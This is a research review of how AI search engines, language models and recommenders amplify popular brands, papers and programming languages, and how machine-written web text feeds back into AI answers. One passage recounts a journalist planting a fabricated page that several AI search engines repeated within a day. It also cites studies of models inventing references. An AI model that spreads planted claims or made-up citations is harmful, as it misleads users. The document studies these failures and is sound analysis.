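Website popularity can also be misleading because a famous brand's own site may have relatively few visitors. A leading shoemaker's site, for example, probably gets far fewer visits than Reddit or YouTube. For home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites. When Chen and colleagues asked about consumer electronics, social media and forums made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. An engine that cites Nike's site instead of a Reddit thread about running shoes is using a less popular source, but its answer may favour a famous brand more.

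AI search engines don't always recommend a famous brand that appears in the pages they retrieve. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of 37,000 runs, reports that leading brands were retrieved for 77% of relevant queries. When retrieved, they were recommended in only 25% to 41% of cases, partly because they competed with other leading brands.

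### A measurement that would test the explanation

To test whether obscure pages spread famous brands, researchers would need to ask an AI search engine and ordinary Google search the same questions. They would save every page the AI engine read, including those it didn't cite, and record each site's popularity and the brands each page recommends. They could then compare a brand's share of recommendations in Google's results, the pages the AI engine read and its final answers.

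If the explanation is right, famous brands should have about the same share on little-visited pages as on popular ones. If the little-visited pages recommend a wider range of brands but the answers don't, the engine must be narrowing the choice, either by counting pages or by drawing on memory. Researchers could separate these two causes by removing every page that names a brand and generating the answer again. If the brand still appears, it must come from memory. Grouping pages with a common origin would also show whether the engine is counting copies.

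Zhen and colleagues compared cited pages with answers. Chen and Koudas recorded the pages that ChatGPT read, and Grossman and colleagues compared the popularity of sites in AI search and ordinary search. None of these studies combined all the measurements for the same questions.

### Subjects that only one page covers

When almost nothing has been written about a subject, a single new page can determine an AI search engine's answer. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. In his account, which the Namibian Sun reprinted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, Germain reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated his claims within 24 hours, but Claude did not.

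Germain's page had no reputation on the subject, but no other pages competed with it. A similar page that invented a winner among running shoes would compete with thousands of reviews. His test covered one absurd topic, so it can't show how often engines make this mistake.

Later coverage can change a chatbot's answer. A reader's comment under Bruce Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a reply Grok gave about a week after the BBC report. The reply still called Germain the reigning champion, but added that he was "self-proclaimed" and that the article was deliberately fake.

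In the software market that Chen and Koudas studied, a vendor's odds of appearing in a ChatGPT answer were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For large internet providers, the odds were 4.2 times as high. If a brand otherwise had a 5% chance of appearing, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 68% and 18%. The pages may not have caused the whole difference, since a vendor that suits the question is more likely to appear in both the cited pages and the answer. But a little-known vendor seems to depend much more on a single review than a famous one does, which also makes a false review more valuable to it.

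Popular subjects can also have gaps in their coverage. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and Google's AI Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. Google rarely shows Overviews for such new subjects. They appeared for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the previous five days and 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer.

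## References and software: what models suggest and what users do

Researchers can compare a model's choice of reference with a scientist's by removing a citation from a paper and asking the model to fill the gap. Software allows a similar test, since many programming exercises come with a worked solution. Shopping choices are harder to compare this way, because nobody knows which shoe a shopper would have bought without an assistant's advice.

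Published papers also show what authors cited before and after they began using language models. These citation records mostly differ from the results of tests of what models suggest.

### Filling the same gap in a paper

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed about 64,000 citing sentences, one at a time. Each of six models received the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. It then named that many works from memory and wrote a sentence to cite them. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences.

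Another model sorted the sentences by purpose. Some used the cited work as support, some disputed it or presented it as a rival approach, and the rest only mentioned it. For the same purpose, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at 3.6. The ratio was largest in supporting sentences and much smaller in critical ones, where Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

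The models also disputed or contrasted the cited work less often than human authors did, in 11% to 17% of sentences compared with 19%. In one paper, the authors cited a study to argue that language models fail to use an understanding of other minds when they make decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper and wrote that models can show such an understanding. The model that sorted the sentences might have misread their tone, so three people also labelled a small sample. By majority vote, they labelled 26% of the authors' sentences as critical, compared with 18% of GPT-5.1's.

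The works that human authors criticized had about 320 citations on average, while those they used as support had about 580. A model that turns criticism into support will therefore tend to replace a lesser-known paper with a better-known one.

Some of the measured gap probably has little to do with a preference for well-known papers. Human authors could cite papers only a few months old, which the models had never seen and which had had little time to collect citations. When Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024, they still found the models' pattern of citing older work, especially in critical sentences, but they did not report the citation ratio for those works.

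The researchers also had to discard suggestions that matched no paper in a large database. These made up 18% of DeepSeek's suggestions and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, compared with 13% of the authors' own references. In a sample of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles, about half were garbled versions of real works. If models garble obscure titles more often than famous ones, the remaining suggestions will look more famous than the full set.

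The human choices are not neutral either. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the models. An author who cites a colleague's little-known paper widens the measured gap between human and model choices, even if the famous paper the model chose suits the sentence better.

### A typical paper and a typical citation

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025), in which models generating reference lists also strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals or conferences. These models favoured more recent papers, whereas those in the gap-filling test chose older ones. Favouring highly cited work can increase inequality in science, but the same summary reports that differences by ethnicity, gender and country were weaker in models' suggestions than in human citations, or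 even slightly corrected.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, from structural engineering to AI. Among the suggestions that Naser matched to real papers, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5 nano. The median paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations.

That comparison may make the models look more biased than they are. Imagine a field with ten papers, nine with 10 citations each and one with 910. The median paper has 10 citations, but the most cited paper receives 91% of all citations. A model that copied human citing habits exactly would suggest that paper 91% of the time. It would look extremely biased compared with the median paper, even though it only reproduced existing popularity.

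In the gap-filling test, the works that human authors chose had about 320 to 670 citations on average, depending on the purpose of the citing sentence. Several of the models Naser tested suggested references with median citation counts in the same range. The comparison is rough, because the gap-filling test reports averages for one field, while Naser reports medians for four. Naser's prompts also asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a good answer would consist of well-known papers.

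Naser's results suggest that models that recommend less-cited papers can also make more errors. The papers GPT-5 mini suggested had a median of 1,036 citations, and only 11% of its suggestions failed to match a real paper. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the median was 362 citations, and 57% of suggestions failed to match. A model that keeps to famous papers has fewer chances to get a title wrong, though the pattern has exceptions.

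One of Naser's remedies, keeping only the titles that at least three models suggest, could make this worse. In total, 96% of those titles matched a real paper, compared with 17% of titles that a single model suggested, so a researcher who uses this filter will avoid most invented references. But the filter will probably remove real but little-known papers too, since few models suggest them.

### NumPy, Flask and Python

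In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python exercises that did not name a library (a package of ready-made code). NumPy, a popular library for numerical calculation, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 exercises whose worked solutions did not use it. Of the exercises in which a model used NumPy, up to 45% had worked solutions without it, depending on the model.

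The prompt included an instruction to use an outside library, but other wordings produced similar preferences. A worked solution is also only one way to do an exercise, so NumPy was not necessarily a bad choice each time.

Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries in total. Twist and colleagues consider this surprisingly few, since thousands of Python libraries are in wide use, but the worked solutions to the same exercises used only 34. The models did overuse the most popular library compared with those solutions.

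The models tended to choose older libraries. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of answers and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining stars (public bookmarks) much faster on the code-sharing site GitHub. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and chose FastAPI more often than Flask. In the exercises, the models used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, in 58% of cases and never used Polars, a newer rival whose stars were growing twice as fast. Stars measure attention rather than quality, so the models lagged behind programmers' interests but did not necessarily choose worse tools.

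The evidence on programming languages is stronger, because Twist and colleagues picked projects that suit Python poorly, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. They tested eight models on five projects, and Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations. No model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety.

The models did not even recommend Python for these projects. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages for each project, their top choice matched the language they had used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. As in the test with US states, the models' usual answers were more one-sided than their stated knowledge.

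Python's share of the training text is unknown for most models, but Python made up nearly 40% of the code used to train StarCoder, an open model. In general exercises that named no language, the eight models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. If their training text had a similar mix, the models strongly amplified Python's share. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers also favour Python when they select training text or fine-tune a model. If so, Python's share of the training data would be higher and the amplification smaller.

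### Popular languages and easy languages

Models may also write better code in popular languages, which would give programmers a reason to prefer those languages. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically, in each of nine languages. The table shows how often two of the models' first attempts passed.

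| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% |

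The problems were the same in every language, so differences between problems can't explain the differences in results. But the same problem can be harder to solve in some languages. In C, for example, programmers have to manage memory themselves and often build tools that Python provides. DeepSeek did worse in C than in Go or Rust, although the three languages have similar numbers of projects.

Among the seven larger languages, popularity explains little of DeepSeek's performance. Python has four times as many projects as Go, but DeepSeek's pass rate is only three percentage points higher in Python. Its pass rate drops steeply for Erlang and Racket, which have at most about a thirtieth as many projects as Rust. This looks more like a model needing a minimum amount of training text than like performance rising steadily with popularity.

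Even the drop may have other causes. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11% of the problems in Racket but none of the 3,011 in Erlang, although 765 of them were easy. LeetCode rejected nearly all of the model's Erlang programs before running them. A score of zero suggests a systematic fault, such as a wrong format, at least as much as a poor grasp of Erlang.

Researchers could separate the effects of popularity and difficulty by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of Racket, or by asking experienced Racket programmers to solve the same problems. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate what AI adds from advantages that popular languages already had.

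They also had coding agents build complete applications. The agents typically needed one or two rounds of correction when using popular combinations of tools, but with niche combinations they often needed five to ten before the program ran. The niche tools therefore took more time, but the agents could still use them.

Neither study measured what programmers later adopted, and no study seems to have linked a model's preferences to the later growth of a language or library. Programmers may abandon a niche language if assistants handle it badly, but an assistant that handles it tolerably makes it easier to try. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence from Twist and Zhang (2026) that coding agents use a more diverse set of libraries in real projects. An agent in an existing project can check which libraries the project already uses, so it has less need for a default.

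### One list of films, three verdicts

Some studies find that language models favour popular items less than conventional recommender systems do. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave models the films a person had watched and asked for ten more. They compared the recommendations with those of conventional methods, which find films with similar audiences or people with similar tastes.

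Their measure of popularity bias is

average of log(ratings) for recommended films − average of log(ratings) for the user's own films,

where "ratings" means the number of people who rated a film. The logarithm prevents one blockbuster from dominating the average. A result of zero means that the recommendations are as popular as the films the person usually watches. The table converts the results into ratios. Its last column shows how often the ten recommendations included a film that the researchers had held back from the person's record.

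| Recommender | Popularity relative to the user's own films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most-rated films for everyone | 4.3 times | 1% |
| Films with similar audiences | 2.6 times | 28% |
| Films that similar people watched | 1.9 times | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 times | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 times | 5% |
| Random films | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

Whether GPT-4 amplifies popularity depends on what its recommendations are compared with. They were less popular than those of either conventional method, so a service that switched to GPT-4 would spread attention more widely. But they were one and a half times as popular as the films people had chosen before, so GPT-4 still moved its users towards hits. They were also about 80 times as popular as films picked at random from the catalogue.

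Low popularity bias is also easy to achieve with poor recommendations, as the random list shows. GPT-4 recommended far fewer of the films people had watched than the conventional methods did. It was at a disadvantage because it was given one person's record, while the other methods could use everyone's.

Users can get less popular recommendations by asking for them. When Lichtenberg and colleagues told GPT-4 to recommend niche films and avoid blockbusters, its typical recommendation was 0.4 times as popular as the user's own films. But its hit rate fell from 8% to 0.5%, perhaps partly because some suggestions were missing from the catalogue and counted as failures.

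A language model can also support a conventional recommender instead of replacing it. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, had a model remove atypical films from a person's record before another program explained the recommendations. The popularity of the films in the explanations then matched that of the person's usual films slightly better, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found that language models introduce new forms of bias into recommender systems but also offer ways to reduce bias.

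### What researchers read and cited

Researchers can ignore a model's suggestions, so testing the suggestions alone doesn't show what researchers use. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at what researchers read and cited.

To study reading, the researchers used 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). The data include whether each visitor came from Bing or Google. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing. The researchers compared the change in which papers Bing visitors opened after that date with the change among Google visitors. This comparison cancels out trends that affected both groups equally, such as a surge in new papers.

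To study citation, the researchers examined 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv and two other archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, recorded how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They treated the date of an author's first abstract to pass a threshold as the date that author adopted a language model. They then compared what each adopter cited before and after that date with what similar authors who showed no sign of adoption cited.

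| Works that people opened or cited | Bing visitors after the chatbot's launch | Authors after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% higher rate | 11.9% more likely |
| Age | 0.18 years younger | 0.38 years younger |
| Existing citations | fewer | 2.3% fewer |

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI help leads researchers to a more diverse set of works. However, the changes in age and citations are small, and the change in age could explain the 2.3% difference in citations, because a paper that is four or five months younger has had less time to collect them. The result does not show that adopters prefer the less cited of two papers of the same age.

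It does count against large amplification in this period. Suppose an author took a tenth of their references straight from a model, and those had 3.6 times as many citations as the works they replaced. The typical number of citations across the whole list, measured on a logarithmic scale, would then rise by a factor of

3.6^0.1 ≈ 1.14,

or 14%. With a ratio of 1.3, the rise would be about 3%. The measured change was a slight fall.

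The method has several weaknesses, most of which Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Their detector covers only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used a model, and misses people who heavily edit the model's text. People also choose when to adopt a model, and the choice may coincide with other changes in their work. Many visitors in the Bing data probably never used the chatbot, which would dilute its measured effect. The launch may also have attracted new kinds of users to Bing, which would change the average even if nobody's reading habits changed.

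### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are a more direct sign that an author copied a model's suggestion. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that matched no known work. Some titles failed this check because of ordinary mistakes even before language models became common, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, invented references made up about 0.4% of references on arXiv and 1.9% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and related subjects.

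Many invented references listed real scientists as authors. Those scientists had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those listed in real references from the same month and field. This resembles the results of the tests of suggestions, but it concerns famous authors rather than famous papers.

The real references in papers that also contain invented ones probably matter more, because there are many more of them. Zhao and colleagues compared these real references with those in papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The papers with invented references also cited more prominent authors in their real ones, which suggests that models had supplied some of those too.

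Inexperience could also explain this. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last-named authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Newcomers may cite prominent scientists because they know few others, whether or not they use a language model. The comparison of real references matched papers by date, subject and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience.

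### Why suggestions and records disagree

Differences in dates may explain part of the disagreement. The citation data of Kusumegi and colleagues end in June 2024, and the steepest rise in invented references began in the middle of that year. Before then, researchers probably used models mainly to improve their writing, which is also the use that the detector picks up. Someone who has a chatbot polish an abstract may never ask it for a reference. The data may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when researchers let models choose their references, which has probably become more common since.

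This explanation doesn't account for the small shift towards newer papers, because polishing an abstract should not change a reference list. Adopters may have used the time they saved to read more, or started using models around the time they moved to a newer subject. Comparing each author's papers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of lasting habits, but it can't rule out such a coincidence of timing.

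Authors also filter what models suggest, and this can reverse the effect of a bias towards fame. Suppose an author has already listed the eight best-known papers on a subject, and a chatbot suggests those eight and two obscure ones. Most of the suggestions are famous, but only the obscure ones are new to the author, so adding them makes the list less famous on average. The gap-filling test can't detect this, because the model's choice replaces the author's instead of adding to it. This account fits the papers with invented references, whose authors evidently did not check everything and whose lists lean towards prominent names.

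The Bing result suggests that search matters too. A chatbot that searches can find papers too new or too obscure for the model to recall, and most audited AI search engines linked to less-visited websites than ordinary Google search did. Liu and colleagues repeated about 600 of their gaps with GPT-5.1 connected to the web, and about 10% of its sentences were still critical, compared with 33% for the human authors in that sample. They reported only the tone of the sentences, so we don't know whether search also narrowed the difference in citations. It might not, because search results often show journal names and citation counts, and such details influenced models' choices in the experiment with altered prestige labels.

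The studies also cover different subjects. The gap-filling test used only papers on language processing, a branch of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded core AI subjects when they analyzed adopters' productivity and used the same method for citations, so the two samples may hardly overlap.

Filtering and dates seem the most plausible explanations, because the invented references fit both. If so, the tests of suggestions and the citation records are both right, but the records describe early users who still chose most of their own references. They offer little reassurance about authors who accept a model's list as it stands. A record of every reference an assistant suggested and which ones its users kept would test this directly.

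Science can also become narrower while individual reference lists become more varied. Hao and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in the title of their *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They studied AI tools in general, not only chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues measured whether adopters cited books, newer works and less-cited works, not how many topics the adopters covered as a group. If a thousand researchers each cite newer and less famous papers, but all on the same few topics, both findings hold. The online shop experiment found a similar contrast between individual shoppers and the whole market.

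## Generated text returning to search results and training data

A model that recommends a running shoe can influence later models only if its answer reaches the web and a later model trains on that text or retrieves it. If this happens often and each round adds to the shoe's lead, a small early advantage could keep growing. Researchers have measured most steps of this loop separately, but there is much less evidence for the loop as a whole.

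### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the pages archived in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The study used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as training text. Software that detects AI writing flags some human text and misses some generated text, so the researchers corrected for both errors. They measured the rate of false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models, and the rate of misses on samples of known AI writing.

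Other estimates of how much of the web is AI-written range from 10% to 50%. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* uses English-language pages from the same archive and a single detector, without correcting for the detector's errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples English websites soon after publication. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only new articles and averages three commercial detectors. Graphite sells search marketing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites from 15 pages each and counts those with mostly machine-written prose.

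| Study | What it counts | Period | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
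| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly generated prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. The web still contains many pages from before ChatGPT, so generated text makes up a larger share of new pages than of all pages.

Age can't explain why Pew found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 33% for English pages in the same archive, and both studies relied mainly on the same detector. But Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of archived pages. If the excluded pages contained no generated text, the share among all English pages would be about 19%, and a detector that recognizes 72% of generated text would flag about 14%. Pew's detector settings were probably also stricter, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from before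 ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. They therefore probably missed more generated text too.

Newer models are making detection harder. In September 2026, He and Govindan created 67 websites with the AI tool of Wix, a website builder. Their detection method, which relies on a free detector called Binoculars, recognized none of them as AI-generated. It also missed every site they filled with text from GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, a commercial detector, recognized all 660 new Wix blog posts they tested, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, together with a free version of Pangram. They estimated how much AI text the two detectors missed by relying mostly on the output of older models, so their 24% figure may be too low.

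The studies also disagree about the trend. In Graphite's count, the generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In the count by Visokay and colleagues, the generated share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. A constant share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, because new pages are added to older ones, but it doesn't easily explain the acceleration. Shop pages, small business sites and old pages rewritten by a model may explain it, since Graphite counts none of these.

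Axios pointed out in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that many articles mix human and AI work. Some of these studies count a page as AI-generated if a person wrote it and a model polished it, while others don't. Such pages may have less effect on what is popular than fully generated ones, because polishing a shoe review doesn't normally change which shoe it recommends.

Generated text is most common on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked group. It was rarer still on American university and government sites, at about 6%. Most of the AI search engines in earlier audits linked to less-visited sites than Google's ordinary results did, so they may retrieve more generated text.

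Generated pages are also somewhat more alike. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning between pairs of pages was 33% higher among AI-written or AI-assisted pages than among others, though both averages were low (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means the same meaning). Differences in subject may explain part of this, since He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly generated sites had a clear financial purpose, compared with 60% of others. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style as the share of generated text rose, but they compared only 33 monthly samples and could have missed a moderate change.

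### Generated pages among the sources of AI answers

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the AI-text detector Pangram classified 16% of those as AI-generated. The table also gives the Gini coefficient of each engine's citations, which is higher when a few websites receive most of them.

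| Engine | Generated share of cited pages | Gini coefficient across websites |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 0.492 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 0.595 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.563 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 0.648 |

The rates for individual engines are probably too low, because pages without readable text count towards the total but can't count as generated. If the share of pages with readable text were the same for ChatGPT as for the whole set, ChatGPT's rate would be about 10%.

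Pangram also misses some generated text. It made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts that Allaham and Diakopoulos prepared. But it classified as human 31% of the 105 articles they took from seven news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If Pangram missed the same share of generated pages among the cited pages and flagged no human ones, the overall generated share would be about 23% rather than 16%. The correction should be smaller if people wrote some of the 105 articles, which is possible.

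Most of the generated pages came from rarely cited websites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the generated pages, while 59% of sites received a single citation. Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the most generated pages, while ChatGPT spread them least evenly and cited the fewest. An engine that draws on more obscure sites may end up citing more generated text, but four engines are too few to establish a link.

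The share of cited pages that are AI-generated seems to be higher for product questions. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, which uses the detector GPTZero, classifies 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those it cited in June. In June the share was 45.8% for questions that compare named things, such as products and restaurants, and 27.5% for other questions. These figures are far above the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for ChatGPT, although differences in detector and date may explain some of the gap. They also conflict with Graphite's own report on new articles, which states that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT.

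Even the higher figures don't show that engines cite generated pages disproportionately. About a third of English-only pages contain generated text, so an engine that picked English-only pages at random would cite more of it than Allaham and Diakopoulos found. Their rate may be lower because their questions about health and politics lead to many government sites.

Ordinary search results contain generated pages too. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and found at least one mostly generated site among the first ten results for 44% of them. These sites ranked slightly lower than others (median position 12 versus 11), so Bing neither favoured nor strongly demoted them.

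### Retrieval software and generated text

Many AI search systems use a retriever, a program that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite human passages, mixed the two versions together and recorded which ones retrievers ranked higher. They reported that retrievers ranked the AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, a pattern they called source bias.

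Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with four retrievers and got the same result. But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries matched with relevant passages, so they also tested retrievers before this training. One of them, Contriever, initially favoured human text. On questions about scientific claims, it ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a relevant generated one first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% for human passages and 31.0% for generated ones.

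Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages that people had labelled as relevant favoured generated text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results.

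Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn to prefer generated text from their labelled training data. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more predictable and to use more specific words than other passages. Generated text shares these features, so a retriever that learns to reward them will also reward generated text. Predictability alone can't explain much of the preference, because the correlation between the retrievers' scores and a measure that is lower for more predictable text was only about −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for predictability as an explanation. But Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages had similar features, so the training data seem to matter.

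These experiments show that training can create a preference for generated text, but they don't show how strong that preference is in commercial search engines, which seldom disclose what retrievers they use. Each human-written passage in the tests also competed with a rewritten version of itself. On the web, a generated page competes with pages that contain different information, and those differences may matter much more than style.

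### Answers built on the model's own articles

A model may respond differently to a page based on one of its own answers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this for Graphite with 1,019 questions, most of which compared named things, such as the best video games of all time. A model answered each question ten times, given the text of pages that an AI search engine had cited. It then expanded one answer into an online article without changing the answer's content. The article replaced one of the original pages, and the model answered ten more times. This process repeated for up to 20 rounds.

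A faster version replaced all the pages at once with ten such articles. A more realistic version ran for up to 30 rounds, adding new articles to the original pages and using search software to pick the most relevant passages from the combined pool.

Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and any other question as collapsed when all ten answers were paraphrases of one another. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions.

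| Version | Collapsed at the start | After one round of new articles | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages replaced at once | 3% | 29% | 88% |
| One page replaced per round | 3% | 23% | 88% |
| Articles added to a searchable pool | 2% | – | 77% |

A single article had nearly as much effect as replacing everything. One reason is that the model cited its own articles far more often than other pages. Graphite reports that when an article first competed with the original pages, the model cited it 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The model's articles answered the question more directly than the other pages. But even among pages with the highest scores for directness, organization and relevance, it cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%.

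The model may prefer its own style, or it may prefer a page that agrees with the answer it would have given anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, the article adds no evidence because the model compiled it from pages it had already read, so giving it extra weight is correlation neglect.

Several features of the simulation make collapse more likely than on the real web. No one publishes new human-written pages during the simulation, each article answers the same question the model will face again, and the same model writes and reads the articles. Generated pages on the real web come from many models and many requests. About 40% of the original pages were already AI-generated, yet only about 3% of comparison questions had collapsed at the start, which suggests that ordinary generated text has a much weaker effect. But a mixture of models may not prevent convergence.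 Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which different models that shared one collection of documents became more alike over time.

Collapse mostly favoured names that were prominent from the start. A name that appeared in few of the first ten answers usually disappeared, while a name that appeared in all ten disappeared only about 7–10% of the time. Chance also affected which names survived. Druck and Smith ran the question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform, nine times from the same starting material, and different names survived each time, as happened with the winners in Music Lab. In one run, a streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers ended up in every answer, while another common name disappeared.

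The answers also overstated how much the pages agreed. A name usually appeared in a larger share of answers than of pages. Once about five of the ten pages mentioned a name, nearly all the answers did too. This narrowing can happen even when a model doesn't favour its own text, so human-written pages that mostly name the same few things could have a similar effect.

### How training on generated text loses rare items

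Model collapse is the loss of variety and rare content that occurs when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models this way, and the output became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original text.

Rare items can disappear even if every model copies the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Suppose that text contains 100 mentions of running shoes, 20 of a leading brand and one each of eighty small brands. A perfect model learns these shares and writes 100 new mentions at random according to them. The next model trains only on the new text. The probability that a given small brand receives no mention is

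0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

A brand with no mentions can't return, because it doesn't appear in the next model's training data. About 29 of the 80 small brands disappear in the first round, and about 67 are gone after ten.

This does not raise the leading brand's expected share, which stays at 20% in every round. In any single history, though, its actual share after ten rounds is typically about 12 percentage points higher or lower. On average, the mentions that some small brands lose go to other small brands.

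Brands with a fixed share of the mentions are more likely to survive when there is more text. With 10,000 mentions per round and the same shares, nearly all eighty small brands would survive ten rounds. But a workshop with only one mention on the whole web still has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round, however much text there is about other shoes.

Real models also make systematic errors. A model may be too small to represent every detail, or its training may not find the best parameter values. Low sampling temperatures and some kinds of preference training favour likely answers, which removes rare items faster.

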